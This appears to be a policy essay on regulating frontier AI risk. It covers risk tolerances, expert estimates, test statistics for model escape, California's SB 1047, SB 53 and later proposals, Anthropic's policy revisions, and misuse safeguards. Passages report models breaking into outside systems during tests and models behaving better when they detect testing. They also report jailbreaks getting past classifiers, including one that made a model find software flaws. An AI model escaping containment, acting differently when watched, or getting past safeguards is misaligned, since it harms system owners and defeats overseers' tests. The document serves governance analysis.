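As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose experts estimate that a model scoring 60% would, without safeguards, create a 5% yearly chance of that much damage. To reduce that chance to 1%, the safeguards must remove 80% of the risk. If a later model scores 80% and the estimate rises to 20%, the safeguards must remove 95%. If the best available safeguards remove only 90%, the later model would leave a 2% chance, and the developer must hold back until it has better safeguards. Campos and colleagues think developers often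 face this last situation because they have few safeguards against the gravest risks and can more easily limit a model's abilities.

The method makes disagreements easier to locate. A critic can accept the 1% tolerance and dispute the 5% estimate, or the reverse, whereas a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" does not separate the two. But the result depends heavily on the estimate, which for catastrophic risks comes mostly from expert opinion.

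### What experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to collect such opinion. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

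For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far above the state laws' threshold. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments add no new AI safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for some of the highest-rated risks:

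| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks came out above 10%. With pragmatic safeguards, five were still above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

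If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or one in 48. HSE's limit for 50 deaths at one site is one in 5,000 a year, about a hundred times lower. The withdrawn HSE guidance lowers the limit in proportion as the death toll rises. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, so the limit would be one in 100 million a year.

That comparison is very rough, because it applies a rule for chemical plants far beyond its purpose and compares the risk from a whole industry with the risk from one site. The experts could also count a financial loss or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

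There are also good reasons to think the estimates are too high. The participants study AI risk but have no record as accurate forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some participants nominated themselves, and worried people may be more likely to volunteer. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths, so they can't show whether the study's estimates are too high. Adding up the estimates for the 24 risks would not give the chance that at least one happens, because the risks overlap, and the study did not ask about that chance directly.

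However, even if the experts' estimate of a 10% risk were a hundred times too high, the yearly risk would be about one in 4,800, still slightly above the limit that HSE applies to a 50-death accident. The safeguards column is weaker evidence because the survey didn't specify the safeguards, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

### What clean tests can establish

Developers can measure some things directly, such as how often a model breaks out of a test environment. Suppose the true chance of failure in each run is p, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

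(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then require about 47,000 runs in total.

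A test programme for unintended access could start from HSE's limit of a one in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Suppose a developer's models carry out a million tasks a year with access to computer systems, and one unintended access in 100,000 causes such an accident. To stay within the limit, the models could gain unintended access at most 20 times a year, or once in 50,000 tasks. The developer would need 150,000 test runs without unintended access to support that rate. If one unintended access in 1,000 caused such an accident, the developer would need 15 million. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the required number of runs rests partly on a guess.

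Containment, meaning technical barriers around the model, can make the task easier. If the barriers stop 99% of attempts, the model may attempt unintended access once in 500 tasks without exceeding the overall limit. The developer could support that rate with 1,500 clean runs of the model and the 99% figure with 300 blocked attempts, though with slightly lower overall confidence. In Campos and colleagues' terms, the rate of attempts is the risk indicator and the rate of blocking is the control indicator. These smaller tests are enough only if the two kinds of failure are independent, and a model that can attempt an escape in a new way may also be better at getting past the barriers.

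All these figures assume that the test runs resemble real use. Suppose one real task in 1,000 runs on a wrongly configured network, where the model breaks into an outside system half the time. The model would cause 500 break-ins in a million tasks. If the developer tested only on correctly configured networks, it could complete 30,000 runs without a break-in and seem justified in concluding that there would be at most 100 break-ins in a million tasks.

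Running 30,000 near-identical versions of one task may reveal little more than running a few. Attackers can search for the rare input that makes a safeguard fail and then use it every time, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave better then.

A capability threshold would be a poor substitute for these measurements under the unintended-access duty. It can show that a model can break into a hospital's systems, but a company that sells security testing may want that ability. The law needs to limit how often the model uses it without permission. A sensible rule would set a maximum rate for access to outsiders' systems, require test conditions that match real use, and require the developer to add further reasonable barriers even when it meets the rate. Each actual break-in would still count as a breach,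 because the rate governs whether the developer may run the model and does not excuse the harm.

### Whether catastrophic risk can be quantified

Sceptics argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an event that has never happened. Frontier models are new and change every few months, so they lack the long accident records that airlines and chemical plants have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that some harms, such as an AI-enabled biological attack, could be irreversible or so large that society has little chance to learn from them. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. A precise figure can therefore mislead, and a company can adjust its assumptions until the figure is low enough.

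Campos and colleagues reply that a company that refuses to state a tolerance still has one. Its choice of safeguards implies that it accepts whatever risk is left, and outsiders can't see how much that is. They would settle for a partial answer in the short term, with a number for the probability and a description for the harm, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. (That is their example of the format, and it would be a very lax limit.)

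The nuclear industry had a similar argument. HSE wrote in its account of the risks from nuclear power stations that many experts thought numerical risk estimates were too uncertain and too difficult for the public to grasp. HSE published the account anyway because it believed that people ought to know about important industrial risks and how operators control them.

The sceptics are right that a court shouldn't decide a case on whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.9% or 1.1%, but that doesn't justify leaving out numbers altogether. A law can require a developer to publish its estimate as a range, along with its assumptions, and make compliance depend on measurable indicators. A regulator also doesn't need a probability to prohibit something that nobody can control. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen once used in industry, because regulators could find no control measure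 they trusted. A legislature could similarly prohibit some model abilities until developers have convincing safeguards.

### Who should set the line

Companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable, although they earn the revenue from a release while the public bears most of the harm if it goes wrong. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

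Competition makes a company's own limit on acceptable risk unstable, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. The research organisation GovAI defends the change on balance in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. That is a fair defence of a voluntary policy, and also a strong reason to take the decision away from individual companies. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

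Campos and colleagues would have regulators decide how much risk is acceptable through democratically legitimate processes, as in aviation. A regulator can employ specialists and revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. But it is a political question how many deaths to risk for the benefits of AI, and an agency that answers it alone will struggle to defend the answer when a company or a minister objects. HSE could point to a judgement by ministers on Canvey Island. The experts in the Delphi study gave developers and public bodies the highest responsibility for dealing with most of the risks, which supports a shared role but doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

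The most workable arrangement is for the legislature to set a level of harm and a rough maximum probability for it, and for the regulator to turn these into indicators that it can update and that developers must show they meet. The maximum should cover the whole industry, because the risks from separate developers add up. If ten developers each had a yearly limit of one in 5,000, the public could face a total yearly risk of about one in 500. The regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among developers and lower each one's share when a new developer enters the market.

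## Choosing the form of the duty

A legislature that has set a limit on risk must still decide what to require of developers. It can demand a result, prescribe a method, or make each developer write a plan and follow it. The choice determines what a regulator can check and whether the state or the developer works out the details.

### Six versions of one promise

A legislature could turn the Accord's promise about unintended access into any of six kinds of duty. The wordings below are illustrations, and all use the earlier draft's definition of unintended access, which is entering a system without its owner's permission or entering a system that is not on a list the developer approved beforehand.

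| Form | Possible wording | What a regulator would check | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad principle | A developer must take reasonable care to prevent unintended access. | Whether the precautions were reasonable, given the danger and what other developers do | File a long memo on why each missing precaution would have been excessive |
| Specific rule | A developer must run hacking tests only on machines with no connection to the internet. | Network settings and test logs | Relabel hacking tests as coding tasks and run them on connected machines |
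| Required result | A developer's models must not gain unintended access to outsiders' systems more than once in 50,000 tasks. | Test results and records of break-ins | Add a million trivial tasks to the count |
| Required planning | A developer must write, publish and follow a plan for preventing unintended access. | Whether the plan exists and the company acts on it | Promise only what the company already does |
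| Disclosure | Before each release, a developer must publish how it tests for unintended access and what it found. | Whether the statement is punctual and true | Test very little and truthfully report finding nothing |
| Liability for harm | A developer must compensate anyone whose system its models enter without permission. | Nothing in advance; a court examines the case after the harm | Run risky models through a subsidiary with few assets |

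Suppose a contractor wrongly connects a test network to the internet, and a model under test breaks into a hospital's server. The company has clearly violated the specific rule, and an inspector could have found the violation before the test began. Under the principle, lawyers would argue over whether a reasonable company would have checked the contractor's work. One break-in might not exceed the permitted rate, and the company might not have violated its plan if the plan never mentions contractors. It could satisfy the disclosure duty just by reporting the break-in accurately. Liability would help the hospital most, if the hospital learns whose model broke in.

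The specific rule is also the narrowest of the six. The company hasn't broken it if the same model escapes during an ordinary coding task.

A law that requires a result lets the company find the cheapest method that works, but it also gives the company a reason to manipulate the measurement. If the limit is one break-in per 50,000 tasks, a company whose models break into outside systems 40 times in a million tasks is at twice the limit. It could meet the limit by adding a million tasks such as renaming a file, without preventing any break-ins. The law would have to define which tasks count.

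Liability suits modest harms better than catastrophes because, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out, a catastrophe may cost more than a developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. California is already trying liability for smaller harms. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation.

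### The argument for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, offer the most developed advice on how specific a duty should be. They treat principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. "Models must be secure" is near the principles end, "developers must isolate models during hacking tests" is somewhere in the middle, and "test machines must block all outgoing connections" is near the rules end.

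Specific rules make clear what a company must do and are easier to enforce. But they go out of date, and they encourage companies to complete checklists instead of thinking about the danger. Principles adapt better to change, and they suit a regulator that knows its goal but not which conduct would best achieve it. However, they leave companies less certain about what is required and cost more to enforce. Because the balance differs between requirements, policymakers should consider the maximum level of specificity for each one and who should fill in the detail.

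Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. A detailed rulebook written under those conditions would probably prescribe the wrong things. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so a regulator can't announce a principle and trust companies to interpret it.

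They therefore recommend that policymakers begin by mandating high-level principles, with specific rules for the few requirements that are ready for them. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how companies comply. They argue that this is feasible because a regulator that could not write a good rule may still be able to judge whether a company's own practice is adequate. The government should urgently build its expertise, and the requirements should probably become more specific over time. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of their assumptions is wrong.

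Politicians who draw on this advice can easily leave out its call for close oversight. A government that adopts the principles without the oversight ends up with something close to the Accord.

### The same argument at the pace of 2026

Progress has sped up since Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the most useful evidence shortly before selling its shares to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of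 2026.

Faster progress strengthens the objection to detailed rules. A law that California passes in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). If METR is right and the pace holds, a rule that fitted the models of January 2027 would be the equivalent of two years out of date when it took effect.

But it also weakens the plan to specify more later, which assumes that regulators learn faster than the technology changes. If they don't, there will never be a good time to write specific rules, and the temporary principle will become permanent. Some practices have also matured since 2024. In announcing a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had run filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons since May 2025, at reasonable cost, and that some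 other companies had adopted similar ones. A regulator could reasonably require such filters now.

The advice therefore still works for safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, but less well for simple precautions. A rule that keeps hacking tests off the internet doesn't become obsolete when models improve and, if anything, becomes more useful. The best candidates for early rules are precautions like this, which don't depend on how capable a model is. For everything else, a statute should set a date by which the regulator must replace the principle with a more exact rule or explain publicly why it can't.

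### SB 1047 and the veto

California has tried or proposed most of these forms in just over two years. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly independent audit and had to give the attorney general the full report on request, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers.

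The bill combined a broad principle (no unreasonable risk) with liability and required planning. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance to it from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any framework to be based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading and to keep pace with the technology. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for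 a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's complaint about size can't have been decisive, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects developers by training compute. His point about deployment looks weaker after 2026, when models broke into outside systems during tests, before anyone had deployed them in a sensitive setting. His demand for evidence was more reasonable, because in 2024 the state had few documented incidents and little independent information about what companies were doing.

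*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the bill was milder than its reputation and mostly required a company to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was, and follow it. That fairly describes the planning duty. But the bill would also have let the state challenge a release because the risk itself was unreasonable, even if the company had followed its plan perfectly, which a duty to plan alone would not allow.

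### SB 53's duty to write a plan and follow it

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. SB 53 followed that September. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", and says it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

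The law requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer assesses risk thresholds, applies mitigations and incorporates national and international standards, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer must review the framework at least once a year. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including making a materially false statement about compliance or failing to follow the framework.

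This gives legal force to a company's own promises, which is an advance on the Accord. If a company's framework says that it isolates models during hacking tests and the company doesn't do so, the state can fine it. But the law leaves the content of the promises almost entirely to the company. The Assembly's analysis notes that the law prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The bill summary reproduced by the law firm Sidley says that a company must describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards, so a company could comply by candidly describing a weak approach.

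*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should go further than SB 53 and require companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. This would revive the central principle of SB 1047. The law would also let agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's own commitments.

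SB 53 probably became law because its requirements are modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. A duty to do what companies already do is easy to pass, but it may not change much until a company tries to do less.

### When a company rewrites its plan

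SB 53 allows a company to do less if it first changes its framework. The company must publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Anthropic's voluntary policy illustrates how a company can weaken commitments it finds too hard to keep.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, and Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without them. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. It keeps a short list of measures that Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do, mostly safeguards it already had. The more demanding measures, such as protecting its models from theft by governments, became recommendations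 for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was competition, as the previous section described. The company's announcement also gives other reasons that matter for anyone writing a law:

- Its capability thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
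- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.
- The federal government had moved slowly and was giving priority to growth and competitiveness.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any law that lets a company decide when its own duties begin would create the same problem.

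GovAI's analysis supports the change on balance but takes several criticisms seriously. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn far more public attention than publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them too. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the old commitment was firm. In fact the policy had long contained an escape clause, at first only for an extreme emergency and, from the second version, for any case where a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The change was therefore smaller than it looked, and the original wording was less honest.

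The details of the rewrite matter as much as the pause. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that can compress two years of AI progress (at the 2018–2024 rate) into one. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic was close to that pace within nine months. At the higher threshold, the company now promises to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, which it says are not "hard commitments". Version 3.0 also dropped references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Later that year, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

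Anthropic's list of policy versions shows three more updates by 26 May. A company should change its plan when it learns something, so frequent revision isn't bad in itself. But a law that relies on the plan needs a way to distinguish changes that strengthen it from changes that weaken it.

None of this violated SB 53. As GovAI notes, Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. This arrangement shows a weakness in the law. Because the state can fine a company for breaking a promise in its legal framework, a prudent lawyer will keep that document modest and put the ambitious promises elsewhere.

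Vague promises are a problem even if the company never changes them. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in the newsletter Model Republic, OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" when critics accused it of releasing a model without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found the wording clear enough, but no independent body could settle the question before the release.

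A legislature could fix part of this fairly easily by keeping the old version of a framework in force until the regulator has reviewed any change that weakens it, while letting improvements take effect at once. A company could then add a new barrier against unintended access immediately, but would need to wait for approval before reconnecting its hacking tests to the internet. This prevents backsliding, but it also gives companies another reason to promise little in the first version, which only a minimum standard written by someone else can address.

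### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The best defence of SB 53 treats it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that disclosure eases the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design safeguards but makes them publish the evidence behind their choices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. On this view, even a weak framework is useful, because legislators can use what they learn from it to decide where stricter rules are needed.

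Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but both finished their work on the report beforehand.

The first year gives the argument mixed support. California moved quickly from evidence to proposals. In September 2026, after the hacking incidents became public, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws within two months. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of the measures he asked for, including a way to shut models down, resembled parts of the bill he had vetoed. But SB 53 did little to produce that evidence. Its duty to report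 incidents mostly applies only when there is death, injury or a catastrophe, so it did not clearly cover break-ins that hurt nobody.

Evidence is also hard to use if companies can choose what to measure. Suppose one developer reports break-ins per thousand tasks, another reports them per month, and a third writes that it "monitors for unusual activity". A legislator can't tell which company is safest or what limit would be reasonable. The law could solve this by prescribing a few common measurements while leaving the safeguards to the companies. Redaction is harder to solve, since companies have legitimate secrets. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing is the kind of evidence a legislature needs, but the public version lacks its most useful part.

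"Trust but verify" is a good approach if verification happens and somebody has the power to act on the results. SB 53 relied on trust and required some disclosure, but it did not require anyone independent to check a company's framework.

### California's proposal for standards set by the state

California's next proposal would change the form of the duty. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November 2026, recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set the baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The California Government Operations Agency produced the report in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts.

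State-licensed independent organisations would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also recommends broader and faster incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protection, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. In Wiblin's account, the company would have to prove that it complies, and a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did. That would be a major change from SB 53, under which the state has to find a false statement or a broken promise.

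The arrangement is close to what Schuett and colleagues advised: broad standards, close outside supervision and requirements that become more specific over time. It also meets Newsom's earlier demand that regulation keep pace with the technology, because an agency can revise a standard without a new statute.

The most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This duty is a specific rule with a number the regulator can adjust, and it depends heavily on definitions. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel AI research as something else. A company might, for example, have an employee approve each experiment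 with one click and call the work human. A cap on the share also doesn't limit the total. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for AI-run research, and 40,000 if it doubled its chips.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a different rule for the same danger. He calls for binding laws that include "speed limits" on self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An inspector can check dates more easily than the purpose of every computation, though the law would still have to define "much more capable". Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period, but Parekh (2026) reports that it is only 14 days. The company presents its voluntary steps as experiments, so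 it could shorten the period at any time. Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, responded to the essay by saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

California's recommendations are not binding until the legislature turns them into law, and it does not return until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has welcomed the state standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI-run research.

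For unintended access, a law along these lines could divide the duty among those best placed to write each part. The statute would prohibit the access and include the few rules that hold for any model, such as keeping hacking tests disconnected from the internet. The regulator would set the permitted rate and the test conditions, and tighten them as the evidence improved. Each company would still write its own plan for meeting those limits and could revise it freely, because weakening the plan would no longer weaken the company's legal duty.

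## Mitigations against misuse and theft of models

A regulator that sets limits and test conditions needs to know which safeguards exist and how well they work. Someone who wants to use a model for a biological, chemical or cyber attack may have to get past several of these safeguards. The developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train it to refuse, screen requests and answers, check who the user is, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and release the model to a few trusted users first. Bengio and colleagues call this layering "defence-in-depth" and consider every current layer flawed. Most layers depend on the developer keeping its model weights secret, because a thief could run the model without any screening.

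### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model learns virology from papers and textbooks, so a developer can filter out dangerous documents before training. Users then can't extract that knowledge with a clever prompt, because the model never learned it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) either left in or filtered out. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities. But the test questions were only a proxy for real weapons knowledge, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds through a web search.

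*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression. It alternated ordinary training steps, which make a model better at predicting text, with steps that made it worse at predicting the unwanted text. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. That model is small by frontier standards, though the trade-off between suppression and retained knowledge improved with size.

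The main drawback of filtering pretraining data is that it withholds the removed knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that another technique, unlike filtering, can produce two versions of a model, one of them for trusted users. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model must learn how code fails in order to write secure code.

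Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for specialised biology models. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. But when the protein study began, nobody had tested how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge to such models.

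An outsider can check filtering by inspecting the filter and a sample of what it discarded. A better test is to fine-tune a copy of the model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns, but the tester needs access to the weights.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. Human raters score the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give answers that score well. In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model and then trains it to resist those attacks.

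This stops casual misuse but not a persistent attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts still got around safeguards about half the time, on models released up to July 2025. If the attempts are independent, the safeguards stopped each one about 93% of the time:

1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5

A developer could truthfully advertise a 93% success rate for safeguards that fail half of all persistent attackers.

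Newer models do better, at least on simple tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and evading defences, even when the tester used any of 30 publicly known ways around safeguards. But the test measured all of Fable 5's safeguards together, and each request was a single message. Long conversations and unpublished techniques are harder to resist.

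Refusal training also makes models decline some harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Anyone with an account can measure how often a model refuses, but a regulator should keep its test questions secret because a developer could train its model on published ones.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The developer can update it in days without retraining the main model, and can choose how cautious to make it. Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by having its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless, which reduces the chance that a disguised attack gets through.

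Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a wider safety margin than any earlier model. Its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief test.

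Three days later the US government put export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders protested that the suspension took a tool away from defenders.

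Anthropic's tests found that much weaker models could write the same exploit code, so the government may have overreacted. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes that verdict to Anthropic, so the claim is weaker evidence than a published CAISI report would be.

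The safeguards have since become less disruptive for legitimate users. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies that figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, and says research questions still go to a weaker model. It also promised users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further 60% cut in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 in November. If both cybersecurity cuts apply to the same kind of use, about 16% of the original blocks remain (0.4 × 0.4).

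Some of that fall came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software flaws. The company says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as the previous ones. Users can see that the classifier blocks less, but they can't tell whether it also lets more misuse through.

Outside specialists can find out whether safeguards work if the developer gives them access. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of Anthropic's earlier classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found vulnerabilities before and after Anthropic deployed the classifiers.

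### Tiered access: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

A developer can also give different users different abilities after checking who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes the two products as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply for Mythos, and Anthropic relaxes only the safeguards relevant to their work.

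| User | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| General public, using Fable 5.2 | Writing exploits and testing systems by attacking them go to the weaker Opus 4.8 | Most research requests go to the weaker Opus 5 |
| Verified security organisation, using Mythos 5.2 | Advanced abilities available | Restricted |
| Verified life scientist, using Mythos 5.2 | Restricted | Advanced abilities available |
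| Business customer, using the Claude Security product | Mythos 5.2 scans code for flaws | Not offered |

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model inconveniences users less than refusing it, because a student with an innocent question still gets a competent answer. The Claude Security product lets a company benefit from the stronger model's ability to find flaws without letting its staff direct an attack.

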